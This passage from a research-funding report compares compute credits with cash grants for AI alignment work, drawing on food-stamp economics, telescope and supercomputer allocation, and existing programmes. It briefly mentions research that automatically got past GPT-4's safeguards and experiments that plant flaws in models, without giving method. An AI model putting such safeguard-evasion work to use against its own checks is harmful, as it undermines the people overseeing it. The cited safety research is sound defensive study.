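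Currie and Gahvari also assume that recipients cannot resell the gift, because a gift they can sell is as good as cash. Cloud companies don't usually let customers sell credits, but a laboratory can use its credits to run a colleague's jobs in return for a favour, which is nearly the same as selling them. It also matters whether recipients can top up the gift with their own purchases, as households can with food stamps but not with a free flat of a fixed size. Topping up is sometimes impossible with compute. A training run that needs 64 closely connected GPUs can't easily use 32 from a grant and 32 from a cloud company. Where topping up is impossible, cash is better for every recipient except one who would have chosen exactly the amount on offer.

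Currie and Gahvari interpret the evidence as showing that governments give so much in kind mostly because givers care what recipients consume. Taxpayers may want poor families to have food and medical care, and will pay for "overprovision", which is more of the good than the families would have bought with cash. In one of their numerical examples, a poor household with an income of 100 receives 125 worth of a good, but would have bought only 112.5 worth if it had received the 125 in cash.

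Food stamps are justified on the grounds that donors care what recipients do with the gift. Funders who want more alignment research care about this too, so the same argument supports requiring recipients to work on alignment. It justifies restricting the gift to compute only if more compute reliably produces more alignment research, since compute is only one ingredient.

### What food stamps suggest about credits

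The American food stamp programme, now called SNAP, is a good test of the theory because most recipients would spend more on food than they receive in benefits. According to *The Effect of Electronic Benefit Transfer* (2018), Southworth predicted in 1945 that such households would treat benefits as cash, and the evidence on how much the programme raises food spending is mixed.

Hastings and Shapiro tested the prediction in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent* (2018), using a retailer's detailed purchase records. Each extra dollar of benefits raised spending on eligible food by 50 to 60 cents. An extra dollar of cash raised it by much less, and the gap remained even for households whose benefits were smaller than their food spending. The Digital Government Hub summary *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent* reports a similar figure, about 50 cents, for the emergency benefits households received during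 the pandemic.

Hastings and Shapiro can match their results with a model of mental accounting, in which people keep separate budgets and don't move money freely between them. If the laboratory with $200,000 behaved like these households, $40,000 in credits would raise its use of compute by $20,000 to $24,000, compared with the $10,000 that standard theory implies.

That figure is weak evidence here, because a professor planning a year's budget may think harder about what the credits free up than a family doing its weekly shopping. But the limits on her spending are often formal rules, not just mental accounts. If an existing grant sets aside $50,000 for computing and forbids her to spend it on salaries, $40,000 in free credits cannot release that money for a student. She would then run $90,000 of compute, and would have no better option however carefully she planned.

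In either case, the food stamp evidence gives some reason to expect that compute credits lead to more computing than cash does, but no reason to expect that the computing will be about alignment.

### Tied to an input or to a topic

The choice between compute and money combines two decisions that a funder can make separately: whether to limit support to one input and whether to limit it to one topic. This gives four combinations. XSEDE provided supercomputer time for almost any topic, while the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project mostly gives cash for alignment. The other two combinations are cash with no conditions and compute for alignment only.

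The hypothetical researcher from the start of this report, who could stay with her present topic or move to interpretability or capabilities, shows how the four differ. Free compute raised the net value to her of interpretability from 7 to 11 and of capabilities from 8 to 12, compared with 10 for her present topic. In this example, the same value in cash could buy that compute or pay for an assistant who would make her present topic worth 13.

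| Support | Present topic | Interpretability | Capabilities | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for any topic | 13 | 11 | 12 | Present topic |
| Compute for any topic | 10 | 11 | 12 | Capabilities |
| Cash for alignment only | 10 | 11 | 8 | Interpretability |
| Compute for alignment only | 10 | 11 | 8 | Interpretability |

The researcher changes topics when offered compute she can use on any topic, but not when offered unrestricted cash. However, she moves to capabilities research. She moves to interpretability only if the support is conditional on working on it, and under that condition cash and compute work equally well.

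Cash and compute for alignment no longer work equally well if she lacks an engineer instead of compute. Compute for alignment then leaves interpretability at 7 and she stays where she is, but cash for alignment still moves her because she can hire an engineer. Cash tied to the topic can do whatever compute tied to the topic can do, and sometimes more, unless one of the practical problems with cash prevents it.

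A funder that compares compute grants for alignment work with cash grants for any topic may credit the compute for extra alignment papers that resulted from the topic condition. A fair comparison changes either the form of support or the topic condition, but not both.

Support tied to a topic can also be inframarginal, meaning that the recipient would spend at least that much on the topic even if the money were unrestricted. For example, a laboratory with $200,000 that spends 30% of it, or $60,000, on alignment might receive a $40,000 alignment grant. If it still wants to spend 30% on alignment, it will spend $72,000 of its new $240,000 total. It can charge existing alignment work to the grant and move $28,000 of its own money to other topics, so the grant adds only $12,000 of alignment work. This meets the funder's terms without any relabelling, because all the work the laboratory reports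 is on alignment. The same grant would add the full $40,000 at a laboratory that does no alignment work and wouldn't do any with unrestricted money, provided the laboratory accepts it.

It may not accept. For a laboratory far from alignment, $40,000 can be much too little to make a change of topic worthwhile.

### What topic-tied money does on its own

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic. He studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. Most NIH money goes to projects that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also issues requests for applications (RFAs). Each RFA sets aside roughly $2–3 million in cash for a fairly narrow subject, such as childhood brain tumours or treatments for opioid abuse.

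If scientists could change topics without any difficulty, they would enter whichever competition offered the higher expected award until the expected awards were equal. Any lasting gap must therefore compensate them for something, and Myers attributes much of it to the difficulty of changing topics.

He measured distance with an algorithm that rates two texts as similar when both often use terms that are rare elsewhere. He compared each RFA with each scientist's earlier papers, which gave him about 20 million pairs of a scientist and an RFA. He then estimated how the chance of applying, which averaged about 1 in 1,800, depended on the similarity and the money available. A larger fund also attracts more rivals, so he adjusted for the number of competitors a scientist would expect. Without that adjustment, he would have considerably underestimated the effect of money.

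Similarity still mattered much more than the size of the fund. In Myers's estimates that measure both in standard deviations, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying by three to six times as much as the same increase in the fund. Hardly anyone with low similarity applied, and the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) notes that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

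The main estimate is that a scientist needs about four times the expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from her earlier work. The 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave this as an extra $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a small change of topic. Myers gives the example of a group that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very close next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. One standard deviation further away is a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, which still involves a viral vaccine in monkeys. In his 2019 summary, Myers puts the expected funding for a 30% change, a size he often saw in the data, at about $4 million, more than any of the NIH's common grants provide.

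The scientist spends these sums on research in the new area and the funder gets the results, so they are not fees for switching. Myers also found signs that more productive scientists pursue RFAs, which may more than offset the extra cost.

Winning a grant changed what people worked on. Myers compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed only because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the aims of the RFA. Both effects faded after four to five years, about the length of a doctorate. A funder who wants professors to keep working on alignment should probably expect to pay more than once, or hope that the students those professors train in the meantime stay in the field instead.

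Moving researchers into alignment may cost less than moving scientists between biomedical topics. NIH staff told Myers that they used RFAs to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, so part of the money may compensate scientists for taking on an unpopular subject rather than for moving away from their previous work. Safety research has been growing quickly, so many researchers may need less persuading. A single piece of biomedical equipment also routinely costs over $100,000, whereas someone moving from one kind of language-model research to another can often keep the same GPUs and most of the same code.

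Myers's applicants were also mostly established researchers. New investigators made up 20% of RFA applicants, compared with 26% in the open competitions. The sample included no doctoral students, who have much less to lose by changing topic.

Still, the pattern probably carries over even if the dollar figures don't. Money tied to a topic draws researchers whose work is already close to it. For alignment, those might be people who study robustness or analyse how language models process syntax.

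### When support in kind goes further

Laboratories often can't buy compute as cheaply as funders can, contrary to the assumption in the theory so far. By the figures in Khandelwal and colleagues' study, reserving a machine from Amazon for five years cost more than three times as much as buying one, though the purchase price leaves out electricity, space and staff. A laboratory that needs GPUs for three months can't sensibly buy a machine, but a funder supporting thirty such laboratories can buy several and keep them in use.

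A discount on compute can outweigh the value lost by giving a laboratory compute instead of cash. The $100,000 of credits in the first table was worth about $95,000 in cash to the laboratory. If the funder gets compute at half price, those credits cost it $50,000 but are still worth more to the laboratory than a $50,000 cheque. Even the wasteful $300,000 gift is worth more to the laboratory than the cash the funder spent on it, if the funder pays less than about 63 cents per dollar of credits.

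Money can't buy some research inputs, such as the activations of a closed model whose developer doesn't sell access to them. In these cases only in-kind support from the developer works, and a cash funder can help only by negotiating for access on the researchers' behalf.

Many universities also charge grants for buildings and administration. At an assumed rate of 50% on top of direct costs, a $150,000 grant leaves the researcher $100,000 to spend. Compute that the funder pays for directly may avoid the charge because the money never enters the university's accounts, though this isn't all gain for research, since someone still has to pay for the building. Credits can also be faster. If a university has to put a large hardware order out to tender, a student may be months into her project before the machine arrives, while an account on an existing cluster could be ready within days.

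In-kind support can also protect the recipient from price changes. IGC's *In-kind transfers as insurance* finds that a 10% rise in the market price of rice in India increased the share of households below a minimum level of calories by 1.1 percentage points. The entire effect fell on poor and rural households, which makes a ration of rice more valuable to them than money. A grant of 20,000 GPU-hours gives similar protection. At £2 an hour it is worth £40,000, which would buy only about 13,300 hours if the price rose to £3. Credits in pounds or dollars don't give this protection, though, and if GPU prices fall, the researcher would be better off with cash.

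The last advantage of support in kind is that it can discourage people who don't need it from applying. Everybody can use money, so a cash programme also attracts researchers who have no need for compute. Currie and Gahvari describe how governments face the same problem when they can't tell who is poor, and how offering a good that only the intended recipients want can sort applicants without any inspection. Free GPU time likewise deters theorists who have no use for it but would have applied for cash.

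An offer of compute doesn't deter capabilities laboratories from applying. To attract mainly alignment researchers, a funder must offer something worth much more to them than to others, such as a set of models with planted flaws or the help of an engineer who specialises in auditing tools.

A funder can add a condition that costs the wrong applicants more to meet than the right ones. Suppose compute credits are worth $30,000 to any laboratory, and the funder asks applicants for a small pilot result on an alignment problem. A group already working on such a problem might need $5,000 worth of time to produce the result, while a group with no interest in the subject might need $40,000 worth, so only the first would gain by applying.

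Currie and Gahvari's model also supports giving less than the ideal amount, or a plainer version of the good, because this can deter pretenders more than it hurts the intended recipients. For instance, a funder might offer last-generation GPUs, which are good enough for interpretability work on a small open model but of little help to a team trying to beat the latest benchmark. Funders should use such devices sparingly because the academics they most want to attract may also be new to alignment, and a newcomer could find the pilot study almost as burdensome as a pretender would.

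### When cash does more

Academics spend much of their grant money on people, and compute credits cannot cover salaries. Tham studied interruptions in research grants and found that laboratories cut spending by over 20% in an average month and by over 90% at the lowest point. Most of the cut came from payments to employees, though other grants softened it. A laboratory in that position would lose the students who know how to use the GPUs, and its compute credits would go unused.

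Funders may also pick the wrong input. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham estimate that academics' inputs are often far from the best level, by amounts that are hard to predict, and that allocating the current budget better could raise scientific output as much as increasing the budget by 40% and allocating it as now. This is a reason to examine a laboratory before giving it compute, and to prefer cash when that isn't practical. Researchers might not allocate cash well either, since they may be responsible for some of the poor allocation.

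Time limits on credits make the problem worse. If credits last twelve months and a new student spends seven of them learning to run large models, she has five months left to use a year's allowance. As the deadline approaches, she has reason to run even experiments that are unlikely to be useful, because unused credits will expire. She also has little reason to tune her code, although better settings can more than halve the length of a training run. If she were paying £2 an hour from a grant she could spend on other things, she would stop much sooner. She could also save unspent cash for a better idea, if the grant's terms allowed it.

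Credits also tend to come from one supplier. A laboratory that writes its software for one company's chips and stores its data on that company's servers must pay full price or move everything when the credits run out. Some recipients stay and become paying customers, which offsets part of what the credits cost the company. Relying on one supplier is riskier when it also develops the models the laboratory studies, because it could decline to renew the credits after an unflattering paper.

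A funder with a bulk discount can avoid several of these problems by giving topic-tied cash along with the right to buy compute at the funder's own price. In the half-price example, the laboratory would get $50,000 in cash and the right to buy compute at half price, instead of $100,000 in credits that cost the funder $50,000. It could buy as much compute as the credits would have covered, or hire an engineer for a few months instead, so it cannot be worse off. The arrangement works less well if the university takes a third of the cash in overheads, and it doesn't work at all for access that only a company can grant. In those cases the funder should give the compute or access directly and still tie it to the topic.

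## How telescopes, synchrotrons and supercomputers allocate time

A funder that gives out compute directly has to choose who gets it. Observatories, X-ray laboratories and public supercomputer centres have chosen who gets time on their equipment for decades, and most publish their rules. They have learned a lot about picking good projects, but much less about moving researchers to a new topic.

### One round at the James Webb telescope

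Any astronomer in the world can apply to use the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), which NASA built with the European and Canadian space agencies. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) runs the competition in yearly rounds called cycles. *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) describes the latest complete cycle.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | STScI publishes the call |
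| 15 October 2025 | Proposals due |
| 1–11 February 2026 | Reviewers meet |
| 13 March 2026 | STScI announces the results |
| 30 April 2026 | Successful American teams submit budgets |
| 1 July 2026 | Observing begins |

Astronomers submitted 2,930 proposals, and STScI disqualified 75 for breaking rules on length, formatting, policy or anonymity. It accepted 254 of the remaining 2,855, or 8.9%. Applicants requested 99,782 hours and received 8,009, about one hour for every 12 requested. The next round, Cycle 6, is more competitive. STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*, a page of observatory news, reports 3,639 proposals for 7,700 hours, with 18 hours requested for each one available.

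In dual-anonymous review, reviewers don't know who wrote a proposal, and applicants don't know who reviewed it. Applicants may not identify earlier work as their own, describe their team's expertise or mention that the project is a student's thesis. Reviewers check the team's expertise only at the end, for the highest-ranked proposals.

In most panels, five reviewers grade each proposal, according to STScI's *JWST How Your Proposal is Evaluated*. They give separate grades for its impact within its subfield, its impact outside it, and its suitability and feasibility. The final grade is the plain average of the three. Some panels then meet to discuss the highest-graded proposals (in Cycle 5, the top 30–35%) and grade them again. STScI accepts proposals in rank order until the panel's hours run out.

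Copying the plain average would be a mistake for a funder that wants to favour a particular topic. Suppose a compute programme replaced "impact outside the subfield" with "relevance to alignment" and graded each criterion out of ten. An excellent capabilities project with 2 for relevance and 9 on both other criteria would average 6.7. It would rank above a decent alignment project with 8 for relevance and 5 and 6 on the others, which would average 6.3. A minimum grade for relevance would prevent this.

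Each panel's hours depend on how much its applicants asked for:

panel's hours = total hours × hours requested in the panel ÷ hours requested in all panels

When telescope time is divided in proportion to requests, a subject with 5% of the requests gets about 5% of the time, however important anyone thinks it is. This rule stops popular subjects from crowding out small ones, and a small subject's share grows if more astronomers take it up. But the rule only follows astronomers' interests and doesn't change them.

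STScI also tells reviewers to accept or reject a proposal without cutting its hours, whereas XSEDE's formula cut everyone's award when time ran short. For compute, the better rule depends on the project. A survey of many small models can still cover half of them with half the GPU-hours, but a training run stopped halfway may produce nothing useful.

Anonymous review is a drawback for a funder who wants people to change topic, because it hides the applicant's earlier papers, which are the best evidence of whether a project is new to her or old work under a new title. A compute programme could look at the team after the ranking, as STScI does, but with the aim of checking for relabelled work.

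### Time outside the ordinary competition

Astronomers can apply for some JWST time outside the yearly round. STScI's *JWST Opportunities and Policies* lists a permanently open call for director's discretionary time, which is meant for compelling observations that nobody could have planned, such as those of a newly discovered comet. The STScI director decides who gets it.

Telescope directors have also used their discretionary time to back a topic. In December 1995 Robert Williams, then director of the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), pointed Hubble at an apparently empty patch of sky for ten days, although some colleagues doubted it would show much. The image, the Hubble Deep Field, showed thousands of galaxies. STScI published the data within weeks, and other observatories were soon studying the same patch. More recently, STScI reserved about 500 hours of JWST's discretionary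 time to look for atmospheres on rocky planets around small stars.

JWST's early release science programmes also came from discretionary time. STScI chose the 13 programmes in 2017, years before launch, to show astronomers what the instruments could do. The data became public at once, so newcomers could learn from real data before writing their own proposals. A compute programme could similarly pay a few teams to run the first large experiments on a new cluster and publish the code, logs and models.

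STScI's *JWST Key Policies* gives most observers 12 months of exclusive access to their data. Large programmes, which need more than 130 hours, and "Treasury" programmes, which produce data for many other projects, get none by default. Reviewers also judge Treasury proposals by how much further research the data would allow. In Cycle 5, 28% of the observing time had no exclusive period.

*No more data protection for the James Webb Space Telescope?* (Horizons, 2023) reported that NASA wanted to cut the 12-month exclusive access period to six months and eventually end it, because the White House had called for open data from publicly funded research. Exclusive access protects a doctoral student who might otherwise lose her result to a bigger team with faster software, but it also keeps publicly funded images from everyone else for a year. Twelve months was still the default for Cycle 6. STScI's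 compromise would suit compute fairly well. Small projects would keep their results until publication, while teams that use a large share of the machine would release their trained models promptly.

### Money that comes with the time

Telescope time comes without money to analyse the data, so NASA adds a grant for American investigators. For Cycle 1 of the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), it committed $60 million, then its largest award of this kind, according to STScI's *JWST Cycle 1 General Observer and Archival Research Budgets Announced* (2021). The cycle offered observers about 6,000 hours, so the grants came to roughly $10,000 per hour. European and Canadian astronomers must seek funding in their own countries.

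American teams submit their budgets after they have won time on JWST, and the reviewers who rank the science don't decide the amounts. STScI's *JWST Grant Funding and Budget Submissions* requires every cost to be reasonable and to fit the goals of the original proposal. At first the amounts depended on a committee of astronomers, and a team whose budget it cut might have to write a second one. STScI set up a working group to consider a formula instead, noting that other NASA missions usually approve any budget under a formula's maximum after a simple check. JWST has used a formula-based approach since Cycle 4, but the committee still reviews the budgets.

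Laboratories that seek compute grants often have to apply separately for GPU-hours and for salaries, and may win one without the other. JWST's teams avoid this problem because one successful proposal brings both telescope time and funding.

Observers may still have to wait for their grant money. Cycle 4 observing began in July 2025, but NASA did not authorise the grant money until December, according to STScI's *Space Telescope Grants Administration*. In August, STScI could not predict how much there would be. That uncertainty would make it hard for a professor to hire a postdoc. A compute programme that promises both money and GPU-hours should have the money in hand before it awards the hours, especially if they expire.

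Joint awards of telescope time and grant money also make it hard to tell whether American astronomers apply for the time, the money or both. European applicants compete for the same time without NASA's money, so comparing the two groups could help, but the Europeans' own grants complicate the comparison.

### Merit and mission on public supercomputers

The US Department of Energy runs two of the world's largest supercomputers for open science, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. It awards most of their time through two competitions, INCITE and ALCC, which have different selection criteria.

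| Programme | Usual share of the time | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|
| INCITE | About 60% | Scientific merit in any field, and code that can use a machine of this size |
| ALCC | About 20% | Scientific merit, and value to the department's mission in energy and related fields |
| Discretionary | About 20% | The centre's judgement, often for preparing code or for urgent work |

Like XSEDE, INCITE lets applicants choose their topic, but it accepts only projects that need an enormous machine. ALCC ties its awards partly to topic, through a mission requirement. This changes which applicants win, but not necessarily what anyone studies, because many applicants work at the Department of Energy's own laboratories, where other grants already pay them to study energy. A capabilities researcher would need a much stronger reason than a scoring advantage to move to fusion.

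Reserving a share of time for a group also has no effect if the group would win that much anyway. NASA has promised European scientists at least 15% of JWST's time on average, but in Cycle 5 they won 26.5% through the ordinary ranking, so the guarantee made no difference. Canadians, who are promised 5%, won 5.6%, so their guarantee could matter in a slightly worse year. Similarly, reserving 10% of a cluster for alignment projects would not give them more compute if they would win 10% without the reservation.

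The National Science Foundation's ACCESS program, which replaced XSEDE, requires more paperwork for larger requests. The smallest tier, Explore, requires little more than a short description, and graduate students can lead projects. The next two, Discover and Accelerate, require proposals of about one and three pages. Only applicants to the largest tier, Maximize, must write a full proposal and enter a twice-yearly competition. Researchers in the smaller tiers receive credits that they can exchange for time on the machines they choose.

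Explore comes fairly close to the freedom of owning a graphics card, because a researcher can try an unfamiliar topic before she has results to show a committee. A funder who wants newcomers should probably start there. The future of ACCESS is uncertain because its current award ends in 2027, as Allen and Taufer note.

### Priority calls for X-ray time

A synchrotron drives electrons around a ring to make intense X-rays, which researchers use to find the structure of proteins and materials. Britain's synchrotron, Diamond Light Source, is free to academics who publish their results. Most apply through regular calls for proposals, but groups of laboratories that study proteins can jointly win a block of time and decide later which samples to bring. A university department could hold a block of GPU-hours in the same way and let students propose experiments month by month.

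Diamond also makes exceptions for urgent subjects. In early 2020 it stopped most of its normal work because of the pandemic, but kept some instruments running and offered rapid access for coronavirus research. One team tested more than a thousand small molecules for binding to an enzyme the virus needs, and posted the results online for drug designers to use.

This was topic-tied access at its most effective, and researchers changed topics almost immediately. But the virus had given structural biologists every reason to switch, and they had little to give up because most other work was suspended. The call let them switch faster, though a funder can learn very little from it about how many people would respond in an ordinary year.

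### Whether the rules move topics

The best evidence that more time at a facility raises output still comes from XSEDE, which cut researchers' supercomputer time in ways that look random. Having more time also led researchers there to spread out across less popular topics. It is much harder to find evidence that a change in allocation rules redirected research toward a chosen topic.

Studies of telescope time have more often examined who wins it. Williams's *An update to Allocating Time on Scientific Platforms in Outer Space* uses regressions to estimate how each of several characteristics relates to the time awarded, holding the others constant. He first analyzed three JWST cycles, found support for the view that bias in awards was falling, and then extended the data to five. Fairer awards might bring in people with different interests, but a study of who wins doesn't measure whether they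 do.

JWST's themed calls are a small test of whether offering telescope time for a topic draws more proposals on it. Cycle 5 had new initiatives for long-term monitoring, which drew 49 proposals, and for work to prepare for NASA's Roman telescope, which drew 33. Together these made up 2.9% of the proposals reviewed. Four Roman projects won 305 hours, just under 4% of the observing time. Nobody knows how many of the 82 teams would have proposed the same observations anyway, so 82 is an upper limit on the number of proposals the initiatives created.

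JWST's records could support a better study. Panels rank enough proposals to fill twice the available hours, so every round leaves a large group of teams that narrowly missed. Comparing them with teams that narrowly won time would show how access affects output. It would show less about how access affects topics, because both groups chose theirs before the panel met. A themed call mostly influences topics earlier, when astronomers decide what to propose. To detect that influence, a researcher would need the proposals themselves, including the rejected ones, to compare what the same people asked for before and after the call. A compute programme can easily keep such records from its first round.

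### Conservative panels, paperwork and the well equipped

Proposals that divide reviewers do worse when competition is severe. Suppose five reviewers grade an unusual proposal out of ten. Four give it 10, and the fifth, who thinks it will fail, gives it 4, for an average of 8.8. A safe proposal that gets 9 from everybody ranks above it, and a panel that can accept only one proposal in eleven is likely to choose the safe one.

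A discussion among reviewers might persuade a sceptic, or it might spread her doubts. But STScI receives so many proposals that it now discusses fewer of them. In JWST's Cycle 3, only proposals under 15 hours skipped discussion, according to *JWST Observers Set World Record for Astronomical Proposal Submissions*. In Cycle 6, most proposals of up to 50 hours will skip it, and proposals of that size should receive about 43% of the time, according to STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates*. Unusual ideas can also get discretionary time, though that depends on one director's taste. A funder could also set aside a tenth of its GPU-hours for projects that at least one reviewer strongly supports.

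Writing proposals takes a great deal of time, most of which goes into proposals that fail. Assuming a proposal takes 80 hours and an academic's hour costs £40, each proposal costs £3,200. With 8.9% succeeding, applicants collectively spend about £36,000 on writing for every award. That is tolerable for a unique telescope, but it would cancel nearly all the benefit of a grant of 20,000 GPU-hours, worth £40,000 at £2 an hour.

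Small compute grants should have short forms and high success rates, as ACCESS's lower tiers do. STScI is asking for white papers with scientific ideas for its largest future programmes, which lets it choose a direction before many teams write full proposals. It may also require lead applicants in Cycle 6 to review proposals in Cycle 7, which would spread the reviewing but make applying more work.

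Generative AI makes proposals less work to write but not necessarily less work to judge. JWST applicants must declare their use of it, and STScI may disqualify a proposal with invented references. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz remark that the people who submitted the most proposals in Cycle 5 won nothing, though they call this anecdotal. Machine learning researchers will certainly use such tools, so a compute programme for them should probably limit each person to one or two applications a round.

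Access also tends to go to people who already have some. INCITE wants code that runs on a very large machine, and XSEDE wanted test runs, both of which are easier for a laboratory with a good cluster. Between 2014 and 2023, the top category of American research universities supplied about 71% of the users of the national computing resources and took about three-quarters of the computing time, Allen and Taufer report. (Much of the country's research happens at those universities, so the figures don't prove that the rules favoured them.)

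Anonymous review may reduce the advantage of an established reputation. In Hubble's first dual-anonymous round, in 2018, proposals led by women did slightly better than those led by men, after years of doing worse. In JWST's Cycle 5, 46% of the people who led successful proposals had never led one before. Applicants who have no cluster for test runs still need a way to do them, which a small starter allocation provides.

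Short deadlines can also favour well-equipped institutions. In March 2026 the Department of Energy opened a $293 million call for AI in science, with the first deadline about six weeks later. Allen and Taufer point out that such calls suit institutions that already have teams, partners and administrators. A professor who would have to change topic to apply could hardly do so in six weeks. Funders who want to attract such applicants should announce the call months ahead and offer a little compute in the meantime.

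## Giving compute to alignment researchers

Academics can already get free compute from several programmes. The main public ones in the United States and Britain accept projects on many AI topics and do not seem to reserve any compute for academic work on alignment. Two smaller programmes focus on safety or alignment. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, runs a cluster for safety research only, and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project adds cloud credits to cash grants for alignment.

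### Programmes for AI research in general

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models that belong to universities, federal agencies and companies. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the pilot began in January 2024 and reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. NSF, which leads the programme, counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners.

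In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a permanent operations centre with colleagues in Texas. The award pays for coordination and management, but not for hardware or research, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The amount of compute available will therefore still depend on what the partners contribute.

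NAIRR's official goals include advancing AI "interpretability, security and trust", speeding up discovery and training workers. In practice, the pilot has been very broad. In 2024, when it had 77 projects, Inside Higher Ed reported that it prioritized societal challenges in fields such as agriculture and health care. A team at Iowa State University was building a model to identify crop pests. A professor at Brown planned tools to make language models' training data more transparent, which is closer to safety research.

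Britain's equivalent is the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and ranked 11th in the world in November 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Running every chip all year would supply nearly 48 million GPU-hours.

UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes the Gateway route for small projects. UKRI, the national research funder, gives each successful applicant up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, but no money. Applicants must work for an eligible British organisation. They may propose work on robustness or on explaining a model's decisions, but assessors also ask how the project supports the government's industrial strategy or other policy priorities.

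The *AI open access call* (2026) offered larger projects between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours each. Its budget was 8 million GPU-hours, enough for five projects of the largest size or 160 of the smallest. The priority areas included fusion, medical research and materials science. An alignment researcher might have fitted under "AI for scientific discovery", which covers new algorithms, but she would have had to argue that her work belonged there. An earlier call, UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*, named AI safety as an example of the basic research it would support.

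The British government's own safety researchers may have had an easier time getting compute. A workshop slide from STFC (2024), a British research council, lists the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) among the bodies with a share of Isambard-AI. That share doesn't help a university laboratory unless the institute passes it on.

Companies also give compute away. Amazon's Build on Trainium initiative is a $110 million investment in university research on generative AI and offers access to 40,000 of its specialised chips, according to NYU's *Amazon Puts $110M Into Academic Generative AI Research*. The support is tied to Amazon's chips, so a laboratory whose code runs on Nvidia's GPUs may have to adapt it first. Amazon can gain future customers and better software for its chips whatever the researchers study. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at NYU, welcomed the money but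 advised academics to work on what large companies neglect. That advice covers many topics outside alignment as well as many within it.

### Programmes for safety and alignment

CAIS has 256 A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, spread across 32 machines. They can supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, less than a twentieth of what Isambard-AI can. CAIS's *New Project Approval Form* limits users to machine learning safety projects that CAIS has approved in advance. Approved projects have no cap on hours, and the lead researcher can add four collaborators without asking.

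CAIS now gives new outside researchers access to its cluster only if they have Schmidt Sciences grants for AI safety, according to its *Compute Cluster* page. The same page mentions 16 professors and lists around 50 papers and projects. One team found an automatic way to get past GPT-4's safeguards, and another built a lie detector that asks a language model unrelated follow-up questions.

When the Alignment Project launched, Amazon Web Services offered it up to £5 million in cloud credits. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000. It had promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but now considers a similar programme unlikely this year.

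Fellowships reach people earlier in their careers. In 2025, Anthropic offered its safety fellows a stipend, a mentor and about $15,000 a month for compute. At $2 per GPU-hour, the compute budget would keep about ten GPUs running continuously. A fellow gets all of this through one application, whereas a professor might have to submit three.

| Programme | Compute for each project | Who can use it | Topic condition | Scale |
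|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Varies | US researchers and educators | AI in general | About 900 teams and educators |
| AIRR Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | UK organisations | AI, with a policy benefit | Depends on spare capacity |
| AIRR open access | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | UK organisations | AI for science | 8 million GPU-hours in 2026 |
| Build on Trainium | Varies | Universities | Generative AI | $110 million |
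| CAIS cluster | No cap, but a queue | Mainly professors with safety grants | Safety only | 256 GPUs |
| Alignment Project | Credits on top of cash | Researchers in many disciplines | Alignment only | 60 projects |

### What eight GPUs can do in 90 days

Data-centre GPUs often come in machines of eight, so one machine for 90 days is a convenient size for a small grant. It provides 8 × 24 × 90 = 17,280 GPU-hours, which would cost £34,560 to rent at the £2 per GPU-hour assumed in earlier examples. Prices depend on the card and the supplier. The same grant would cost about £26,000 at £1.50 per GPU-hour or £52,000 at £3.

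That is enough to repeat the *Latent Introspection* project, including its failed designs, almost 29 times. It would also cover the 15,600 GPU-hours that the hypothetical interpretability lab lacked.

GPU hours are useful only if the model fits in memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, needs 140 GB for its weights alone. An A100 has at most 80 GB, so the model needs at least two cards, which leaves 20 GB for everything else. Part of that holds a cache for the text processed so far. For a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, so 20 GB holds at most 60,000 tokens, or thirty conversations of 2,000 tokens each.

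Researchers can compress the weights to 4 bits each, which shrinks the model to 35 GB and lets it run on one card. This is fine for many experiments but riskier in interpretability, because the compressed model's internal numbers differ slightly from the original's.

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. A common method of fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for the gradient (how the weight should change) and twelve for the optimiser's records. Changing every weight of a 70-billion-parameter model this way takes 1,120 GB, but eight 80 GB cards have only 640 GB. Another method needs less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, which eight cards can do easily.

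| Experiment | Memory before working space | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model | 16 GB | One card |
| Training a small add-on to a 70-billion-parameter model, compressed to 4 bits | 35 GB | One card, slowly |
| Planting a flaw by changing every weight of an 8-billion-parameter model | 128 GB | Eight cards |
| Reading the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits | 140 GB | Eight cards |
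| Changing every weight of a 70-billion-parameter model | 1,120 GB | Neither |
| Running a trillion-parameter open model at 16 bits | 2,000 GB | Neither |

*Two cards are the minimum for both experiments in the eight-card rows, but they leave little working space.*

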